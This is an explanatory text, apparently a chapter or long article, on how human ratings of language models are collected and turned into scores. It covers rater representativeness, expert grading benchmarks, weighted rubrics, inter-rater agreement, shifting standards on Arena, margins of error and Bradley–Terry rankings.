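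Screening can also narrow the range of opinion. If the evaluator keeps only raters who agree with the research team, agreement will rise partly because the screening removed people with other tastes. Such screening is sensible when the task has a correct standard, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it is harder to defend when measuring what people like.

### Whose preferences the raters represent

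In 2024, a dataset called PRISM linked ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries to survey answers about their backgrounds and views. The participants talked with 21 models. Researchers could use the data to study how preferences varied among raters instead of treating them as interchangeable.

HUMAINE included more people, but not from a wider geographic range. Petrova and colleagues recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, then weighted the results to match each country's census. This is similar to the reweighting of task categories above, but applied to groups of people instead of kinds of prompt. If older people make up a smaller share of the raters than of the population, each of their votes counts for more.

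Age affected the rankings most. Among 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older participants. Smaller samples make a group's ranking less certain, but the groups were similar in size, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain why age stands out. A developer who relied on young volunteers could choose a model that older customers like much less.

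Census weighting corrects only for the traits it includes. HUMAINE did not stratify by gender, education or income, and everyone in it had signed up for paid online studies. A 70-year-old who signs up for such studies is probably more comfortable with computers than most people of that age, and giving that person's vote more weight won't make it more typical. Petrova and colleagues also work for the company that supplied the participants, which has a commercial interest in the finding that careful recruitment matters. They have released the data, so others can check the result.

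### Collecting votes in French

Most public preference data are in English. French made up about 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection from Arena's early operators, and only 0.16% of the text used to train Meta's Llama 2. A model can therefore improve by the standards of English-speaking raters while its French remains stiff or has the wrong tone, and the usual ratings would barely reflect the problem.

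The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened compar:IA in October 2024 to collect such judgments. A visitor enters a prompt, reads two unlabeled answers and can continue the conversation before voting. The site then reveals the models' names and estimates the energy each answer used. By 7 February 2026, it had gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, about 89% of them in French. The government publishes the data under an open license after removing the roughly 5% of conversations in which an automated filter detects personal information.

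This is a large body of evidence about how French-speaking visitors choose between models, but it is hard to know who those visitors are. Compar:IA collects no demographic information, so nobody can reweight the votes as HUMAINE did. Pix, a national digital-skills program, has added the site to its AI course and expects more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026, which could tilt the data further toward schoolwork. The site's French identity may also encourage visitors to ask more about French culture than they would elsewhere. Termignon and colleagues describe the site's leaderboard as indicative and warn against using it to predict professional performance. Style can also sway these voters, as it does on Arena.

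Even an imperfect sample is a considerable improvement for a language with little public data. The team has been adapting the site to other European languages, starting with Danish, and aims to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each. It is also considering separate arenas for professional work, where a known group of participants could submit prompts under stricter access rules.

### Experts judging finished work

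GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use experts to judge finished files such as spreadsheets, floor plans and videos. In GDPval, a professional from the relevant occupation sees the request and ranks two or more unlabeled pieces of work, which may come from models or from another professional. The professional can sometimes still tell where the work came from. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

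When OpenAI published the benchmark in October 2025, graders rated the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude stood out for layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was more accurate, so even experts reward presentation as well as correctness. In later results, the top model matched or beat the professional about 74% of the time.

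The current ranking on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but compares models with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The points are Elo ratings of the models' relative strength, so they don't measure how often a professional would have done better.

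The Remote Labor Index compares AI systems' work with freelancers' originals on 240 projects, which took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

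The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. At launch in October 2025, the best system managed 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Part of that rise may reflect a better set-up, since the newer models had larger budgets and a second agent that criticized their drafts. The latest scores, in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, are much higher again:

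| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

With 240 projects, sampling error alone is about six points either way on the top score. Fable 5.2's lead is far larger than that, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are roughly one project apart.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work passed. This is less reassuring because almost everything failed in 2025. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Agreement matters more now that many projects are near the pass mark, and the researchers expected it to fall as the work became more complex.

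### "A client would accept this" and "I liked this answer"

One Remote Labor Index project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering the picture from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. Someone who was asked only whether they liked the picture might well have said yes. A client who planned to build from the design would have rejected the work, but only after opening the 3D file.

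Evaluators who are asked whether work is acceptable have to read the brief, open all the files and set personal taste aside. If they are asked whether they like it, they can answer from a first impression alone, and the question sets no minimum standard.

Work can also be acceptable even when evaluators prefer someone else's. OpenAI asked other experts to re-examine GPT-5's losses in GDPval. They called about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and thought GPT-5 had done better in about 23%. In the remaining cases, nearly half, the work was usable but the professional's was stronger. A win rate counts all of these as losses. The Remote Labor Index has a related weakness. Its scale combines whether a client would accept the work with whether it is as good as the freelancer's, so evaluators have no clear way to rate work that is good enough but slightly worse.

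The reasonable client is also imaginary. Real clients ask for changes, overlook some faults and object to others that an evaluator would forgive. The research group Epoch AI came closer to a real customer by testing models on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the group's rubric. A manager who has to redo the remaining third may save little time, even if the draft made a good impression. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later reported that none of six models tested, including the two in the title, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

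## Choosing the question that raters answer

The wording of the question can change the verdict on an answer even when the rater and the task stay the same. In the invented tenancy case, the warm answer drafts a courteous letter but gives sixty days as the deadline instead of thirty, while the curt one gives the right form and deadline in three lines. Five kinds of question might produce these results for the warm answer:

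| Format | Possible result | What it can show | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Beats the curt answer | Which answer the rater likes better | Little time, but there is no sign of whether either answer is good enough |
| Choice with "tie" and "both are bad" | "Both are bad", from a rater who spots the wrong deadline and finds three lines too few | Whether either answer meets the rater's minimum standard | Little extra time, but a rejected pair no longer shows which answer was better |
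| 1–7 scale | 5 | Roughly how good the answer is, without an opponent | Raters use the numbers differently, and one number can hide a serious error |
| Separate ratings | Clarity 7, completeness 5, accuracy 2 | Where the answer is strong or weak | More time per answer, and someone must decide how much each quality counts |
| Weighted rubric | 3 points out of 28 | Which requirements the answer met | Hours of expert work on each prompt before any rating starts |

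Evaluators can combine formats, as OpenAI did when InstructGPT's labelers scored each output and then ranked them all.

### Weighted rubrics

The 3 points come from a rubric that a housing lawyer might write for the tenant's question:

| Criterion | Points | Warm answer | Curt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the thirty-day deadline | +10 | No | Yes |
| Names the right form | +7 | No | Yes |
| Sets out the tenant's argument | +5 | Yes | No |
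| Drafts a letter to the landlord | +4 | Yes | No |
| Acknowledges the tenant's frustration | +2 | Yes | No |
| States a wrong deadline | −8 | Yes | No |
| **Total out of 28** | | **3 (11%)** | **17 (61%)** |

The curt answer wins easily with these weights. If the lawyer dropped the penalty and counted the other five criteria equally, the warm answer would win three to two.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores answers in health conversations in much this way. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports in a comparison that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model decides which ones an answer meets. HealthBench sets no minimum standard, so an answer can make up for a dangerous omission with points from other criteria.

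Zheng and colleagues tried to fix this in their own benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Each case has 30 yes/no criteria, and an answer gets no credit unless it meets at least ten. Because all the criteria count equally, an answer can still pass without meeting the most important one. The researchers based the threshold on answers written by physicians, which met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria on average. *Rubricon* (2026) likewise reports that the human-written answers in HealthBench score poorly on HealthBench's rubrics.

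Rubrics mostly count what an answer includes, which favors long answers. A physician's reply may fail many criteria just because it is short. HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains.

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark from Google DeepMind, uses rubrics to grade finished files such as reports and spreadsheets. It has 200 professional tasks and 14,284 criteria, about 71 per task. Experts gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 5, with no penalties, and an answer's score is the weighted share it meets:

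$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $s_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Four older models all reliably met 6,396 of the criteria, so Singh and colleagues also report a score on the remaining, harder ones. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% overall but 56.6% on the harder criteria. A high total on a long rubric can therefore come in large part from requirements that every recent model meets.

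Writing rubrics is slow, but evaluators can reuse the criteria for every new model. An expert spent three to eight hours on each MKA task, including the time to prepare the files and solve the task. Physicians spent eight to sixteen hours on each case for the Chinese benchmark, and review took another two to four hours per case. The whole set cost roughly 1.6 million yuan.

A rubric also reflects its author's view of what matters. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators who independently wrote rubrics for the same questions listed 10.7 criteria on average, and any two of them differed by an average of 3.6. Matters of taste are especially hard to write down in advance. The guidelines for *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks, favor objective criteria and allow unavoidable subjective preferences only as optional criteria. To learn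 whether people enjoyed reading an answer, an evaluator still has to ask them.

OpenAI now uses both rubrics and separate ratings for health. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), some physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and others rated those answers against models' answers for accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and help with health decisions. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers scored higher than the physicians' on all five qualities. The raters were again physicians, so the result doesn't measure how satisfied patients would be.

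### What a single score leaves out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how well a single score reflects different kinds of error. They collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request.

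The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. False statements and misreported source material lowered it much less, so a model could make more of these errors with little drop in its average rating.

Part of the problem is that raters miss errors, especially when an answer sounds sure of itself. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write in different styles, and crowdworkers checked 1,500 of the resulting answers. The researchers checked 300 themselves, about 60 per style, to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error were:

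| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although these had at least as many as the ordinary ones. (The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers.) The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, yet crowdworkers reported more errors in them. The researchers weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for a few debatable cases to explain.

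Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Training on such scores could therefore teach a model to sound confident whether or not it is right. Llama 2 13B Chat, the only model in the experiment trained with full RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in other ways too.

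### Absolute ratings in HELM Instruct

In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024) argued for rating separate qualities on fixed scales. GPT-4's Arena rating at the time, 1162, showed that it was stronger than lower-rated models, but not how often it made things up or how much of a question it usually answered. The researchers had raters score four models' answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Each score had its own description.

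Rating each quality separately gave detail that a win rate would not have. GPT-4 did best overall, especially in helpfulness and completeness. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 was the most understandable and harmless, often by a narrow margin. Many models scored nearly perfectly on understandability but did worst on helpfulness and conciseness.

Accuracy isn't one of the five qualities, so the tenant's wrong deadline would affect the ratings only if a rater noticed it and counted it under another quality, such as helpfulness. Raters also have trouble judging qualities separately. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as false more often, although an answer's truth doesn't depend on the prompt it's paired with. They seem to have formed a poor general impression and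 let it affect their other judgments.

Separate ratings cost more than a single score. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for overall scores on a pair of answers and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors. HELM Instruct paid two Mechanical Turk workers a total of $0.76 to rate each answer, before the platform's fees.

### Controls that every format needs

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, or they may judge it by the developer's reputation. Arena reveals the names only after the vote. Evaluators should also remove signatures and other obvious clues where they can without changing the answer.

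The position of the answers also needs to be random. Suppose 10% of raters always click the left-hand answer without reading. If model A is always on the left, it will win 55% of comparisons against an equally good model. Random order brings this back to 50%, but the careless votes still add noise. If 60% of attentive raters prefer A, its measured win rate will be 59%. Showing some pairs again with the sides reversed helps reveal how many raters are choosing by position.

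Written instructions should define each quality and give examples of borderline cases. They should also say whether raters should judge by their own preferences or by what the person who asked would want. The order of the questions matters too. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters who checked for specific errors before giving an overall score gave those errors more weight than raters who gave only the score. An evaluator who wants an unprompted opinion should ask for the overall score before asking about errors, or ask a separate group for it.

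Attention checks identify raters who aren't reading. Hosking and colleagues used answers to the wrong prompt as a check, and crowdworkers in their first experiment rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. In the second experiment, which had a similar set-up, crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers found, so careful reading doesn't guarantee that a rater can judge accuracy.

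Zhang and colleagues tested their raters' judgment more directly, using 17 answers that the researchers had scored themselves. They kept Mechanical Turk workers who came within one point of the right score more than 85% of the time. This is a fairly loose standard on a five-point scale, since someone who always answered 4 would be within a point whenever the right score was 3 or more.

Raters need time to check claims. Hosking and colleagues told theirs to use Wikipedia or Google, but median pay of just over £13 an hour implies that they spent less than three minutes on each pair. Raters can notice repetition in that time, but they can rarely verify several facts in two answers. Paying by the hour, or giving raters a short list of claims to check, would make the instruction more realistic.

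### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, and more often if most answers deserve the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In this invented example, two raters judge whether 100 answers are acceptable:

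| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **A rejects** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 answers, so $P_o$ is 0.80. Each accepts 80% of the answers, so by chance both would accept 64% and both would reject 4%, making $P_e$ 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each rater accepted only half the answers and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60.

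The same calculation makes some published agreement rates look less impressive. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77.0% of the time, so much of their agreement could have come from chance. The table sets this beside two other studies of yes/no criteria:

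| Source | Who judged | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Physicians, on health answers | 77.5% | About 65% | About 0.36 |
| *Rubricon* | Non-experts compared with experts, on professional tasks | 64.0% | About 50% | 0.28 |
| Singh and colleagues | Experts, on finished professional files | 99.8% | About 58% | 0.996 |

The last figure uses a version of kappa for more than two raters. It is so high because the experts were checking computed values, required fields and explicit formatting rules. They could agree completely about these and still disagree about which report they would rather receive.

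Kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree, if almost every answer passes or almost every answer fails. Evaluators should publish the raw agreement and the pass rate along with kappa.

### Careless raters or different tastes

Low agreement may mean that raters are careless, know different things, lack information about the task or want different things from an answer. Replacing the raters helps only with the first two.

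Showing people some of the same answers again after a few weeks is a simple way to distinguish careless raters, who will often contradict themselves, from people with settled tastes, who will mostly repeat their choices. Raters who consistently choose wrong answers on questions with known solutions probably need training or expert help.

A few bad raters don't seem to account for the disagreements among HealthBench physicians. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

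Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out context, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where medicine had no settled answer, the rate was only 13.4%, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. Clearer prompts would remove some disagreement, but the type of uncertainty, if any, explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so the study can't show how much of the rest came from individual physicians' inconsistency and how much from lasting differences of opinion.

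Raters' tastes are most likely to differ on qualities such as length and tone. In HELM Instruct, people and model judges disagreed most about conciseness and understandability. Some tenants would be grateful for the three-line answer and others would find it rude, and neither group would be wrong. If 60% of raters consistently prefer the warm style and 40% the curt one, reporting only the majority's choice hides that many users might be happier with a different setting.

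### How standards rose while the models stayed the same

Another weakness of absolute judgments is that people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, November 2026) examined 1,260,967 blind votes that visitors to Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Every vote compared two models with fixed versions, either dated releases that the developer had promised not to change or models with published weights. Visitors could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad.

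For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, which is large compared with the average share of 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The ranking barely moved in 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes. Visitors who picked a winner chose the stronger model about 66.5% of the time, with no trend over the year, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, but the researchers had few votes and models from that year.

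Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple threshold model. A voter sees two answers of perceived quality $q_a$ and $q_b$ and has a minimum standard $r$. The voter rejects both answers if

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

and otherwise chooses the better one. Suppose the answers seem worth 6 and 5 points. A voter with a standard of 4 chooses the first, while a voter with a standard of 7 rejects both, even though the first answer is still better. Under this model, "both are bad" votes can increase because voters raise their standards, because they look more closely and notice more faults, or because the answers really get worse.

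The researchers tested several reasons the answers might have got worse. A shift to harder questions didn't account for the rise, which was still 1.30 points a month for easy, single-turn English prompts. Changes in how developers ran supposedly fixed models didn't account for it either, since it also appeared for models whose answers stayed about the same length. Nor did changes to Arena's website. The data contain no prompt text, so subtler changes in what people asked remain possible.

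The change also appeared within individual voters. Among 24,508 voter identifiers seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. (Arena based the identifiers on network addresses, so some may cover several people.) Newcomers also became harsher, with the share of "both are bad" among first recorded votes rising by 1.25 points a month. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next, so the standard probably rose gradually as people got used to better AI.

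Over the same period, the models on Arena improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%. A company that tracked only this share could have concluded that its users had gained nothing from the improvement.

The remedy is to keep some unchanged models in the evaluation as references. If "both are bad" votes rise by six points for a product and by five for the reference models over the same months, only about one point is likely to reflect a change in the product. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 fixed models, correcting each for the monthly changes in pairs that didn't include it. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, although three models still showed a significant increase. They suggest that fixed pairs of prompts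 and answers would be a stricter reference, because new prompts couldn't affect the result. They also recommend asking raters for a forced choice and a separate judgment of acceptability in every comparison.

The corrected figure is the right one for deciding whether a product has changed. The raw figure also matters for measuring how satisfied people are now, because users who have come to expect more really are less satisfied with the same answer.

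## Turning judgments into scores with margins of error

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare a new model's answer with its predecessor's, all on different prompts, and 540 prefer the new one. The win rate is 54%, but another 1,000 raters and prompts would give a slightly different figure. The standard error estimates how far such a figure typically falls from the true rate. For a share $p$ of $n$ independent votes, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the usual formula:

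$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 50.9% to 57.1%. The new model is probably better, but its lead could be tiny.

### How many votes to collect

Before collecting votes, an evaluator should choose the smallest lead worth detecting. If the true win rate is $\delta$ away from 50%, the number of votes needed is about

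$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size. Telling 52% from 50% therefore takes about 4,900 votes. With that many votes, the standard error is 0.71 points, so a win rate has to exceed 51.4% to be statistically significant.

Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed, so a 51% win rate would take 19,600 votes. A 56.8% win rate, like GPT-4.5's over GPT-4o, takes only about 420.

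If raters score answers separately, the evaluator should subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt and average the differences. A hard prompt tends to lower both scores, and the subtraction removes that shared effect. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator needs half as many prompts for the same precision.

Picking the best of many versions also tends to overstate its win rate. If a developer compares ten versions with an old model that is exactly as good, using 1,000 votes for each comparison, the highest win rate will be about 52.4% on average. The developer can check the winner with new votes.

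### Votes that are not independent

These calculations assume that each vote comes from a different rater and a different prompt. In practice, one rater may cast dozens of votes, and someone who likes short answers will favor the same model repeatedly. If each rater casts $m$ votes and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

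If votes from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, 4,900 votes split evenly among 490 raters give about as much precision as 2,600 independent votes. Split evenly among 49 raters, they give only as much as about 450. Repeating prompts has the same effect, so an evaluation that reuses both raters and prompts has to account for both.

The loss can be large on real tests. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage. Repeating a model judge's rating adds even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by one model gave as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. It estimated that ten more ratings from the most repetitive model would add almost nothing.

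A common remedy is to estimate the error by resampling whole raters or whole prompts. However, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that this still underestimates the error when there are few raters or prompts to resample. An evaluator with ten raters should therefore recruit more people before asking the same ten for more votes.

Many published margins of error are probably too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

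### From win rates to Bradley–Terry scores

With dozens of models, a table of every pair's win rate is hard to read, and some pairs will have few votes. The Bradley–Terry model, which reward models use to score answers, can instead give each language model a single score.

It starts from odds. If model A beats model B 60% of the time, the odds are 3 to 2. If B also beats C at 3 to 2, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the odds multiply, so A should beat C at 9 to 4, or 69% of the time. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each model $i$ can then have a strength $\theta_i$ such that

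$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - \theta_j \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Real votes rarely fit perfectly. In this invented example, each pair of models meets 100 times:

| Pair | Actual wins for the first model | Wins predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 58.5 |
| B against C | 60 | 58.5 |
| A against C | 65 | 66.5 |

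The standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. At that point, each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, which is 125 for A, 100 for B and 75 for C. Because the totals are evenly spaced, we can set B's strength to 0, A's to $d$ and C's to $-d$. A's predicted total is then

$$100\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}}\right)$$

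Trying $d = 0.30$ gives 122.0 wins, which is too few, and 0.35 gives 125.5, which is too many. The answer is about 0.343.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to a scale like that of Elo chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Multiplying natural-log strengths by $400/\ln 10$, or about 173.7, puts A 60 points above B and 119 above C. A lead of $D$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

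$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

| Lead in points | Expected win rate | Direct votes needed to detect it with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 14 | 52.0% | 4,900 |
| 30 | 54.3% | 1,060 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |

A long ranking can cover a small range of quality. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena's first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, a lead of about 56 points. Most pairs of models on Arena had tens to hundreds of votes, too few to directly separate models with neighboring ranks.

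The fit partly makes up for this by using votes against shared opponents. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models on data science work, has 2,038 votes spread over 66 pairs, or about 31 per pair. Alone, 31 votes give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. But each of the twelve models appears in about 340 comparisons, and all of them help estimate its score.

*DSArena* estimates its margins with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing votes, refits the scores each time and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. LMArena, as Arena was then called, replaced the bootstrap with a direct formula to save computing time. To tell whether one model beats another, an evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference between their scores, because the models' separate intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant.

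The original Elo system instead updates both competitors' ratings after every match, so the order of the matches affects the final ratings. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, but *am-ELO* (2025) argues that it makes little sense for models whose abilities don't change between votes.

### Ties

The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so evaluators have to decide how to handle them. Suppose A gets 40 votes, B gets 30 and 30 are ties. Dropping the ties gives A a win rate of 57%. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives 55%. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Arena counts a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss, which is equivalent to counting ties as half-wins.

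Another option is to model ties directly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the Rao–Kupper model, which adds a threshold $\eta$ below which raters can't tell two answers apart:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j-\eta)}}$$

The chance of a tie is 1 minus the sum of both models' chances of winning. With $\eta$ at 0.5, two models with equal scores tie 24% of the time, and models 100 points apart tie 23% of the time.

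All these methods treat a tie as evidence that two models are close in strength. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions this interpretation. If the prompt is just a greeting, a tie may show only that the prompt was too easy. Votes that both answers are bad also need a separate count, because counting them as ties hides that neither answer was acceptable.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

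A model can win votes because its answers are longer or better laid out. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, separate this effect by adding differences in style to the regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_i - \theta_j + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Each $z_k$ measures how the two answers differ in one feature, and $\gamma_k$ measures how much that feature affects the vote. The features are length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the calculation is

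$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{L_i - L_j}{L_i + L_j}$$

Dividing by the two answers' total length makes the difference proportional, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

The regression can estimate $\gamma$ because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. If a model wins more often than its strength predicts when its answer is the longer of the two, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

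As an invented example, suppose model A beats model B 58% of the time, and A's answers are 600 tokens long while B's are 400. The log-odds of 58% are 0.32, and $z_{\text{length}}$ is 0.2. If $\gamma$ for length is 1, length accounts for 0.2 of the 0.32. The remaining 0.12 corresponds to an estimated win rate of 53% if both models wrote answers of the same length. On Arena, such adjustments changed the ranking noticeably.

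The 53% isn't a measure of A's "true" quality, because the adjustment relies on observed votes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may go together with substance. For example, working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. The regression may then treat votes for better reasoning as votes for length.

Formatting can also make an answer more useful. A tenant who has to fill in a form, attach evidence and file by a deadline will find three numbered steps more helpful than the same facts in one dense paragraph. An experiment could show raters the same answer in both layouts and measure the effect on votes, but someone would still have to judge whether that effect reflects real usefulness. The answer probably depends on the task, but the regression uses the same $\gamma$ for poems and legal advice.

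The adjustment also doesn't remove the effects of style features that nobody measured. Arena's *sentiment control* extends it to emotional tone, but the same caution applies, because a positive tone may itself go with better answers. Evaluators should publish both the raw and adjusted scores, because the raw score measures how people judged the answers they actually received.

### What one score hides

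In the example with models A, B and C, the fit depended only on each model's total wins. Results of 65, 65 and 60 would have produced the same totals, and therefore the same scores, as 60, 60 and 65. Scoring by total wins resembles a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters disagree, a Bradley–Terry fit to their pooled votes ranks options by their average chance of being preferred to the others, the same order as a Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited votes and pairs chosen uniformly at random, so real leaderboards match this order only approximately.

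As a result, a model's rank can depend on which other models are being compared. Suppose model A writes warm answers, models B and C write curt ones, and B is better than C. Of 100 raters, 55 like warmth and rank the models A, B, C. The other 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Choice of the 55 | Choice of the 45 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A wins 55–45 |
| A against C | A | C | A wins 55–45 |
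| B against C | B | B | B wins 100–0 |

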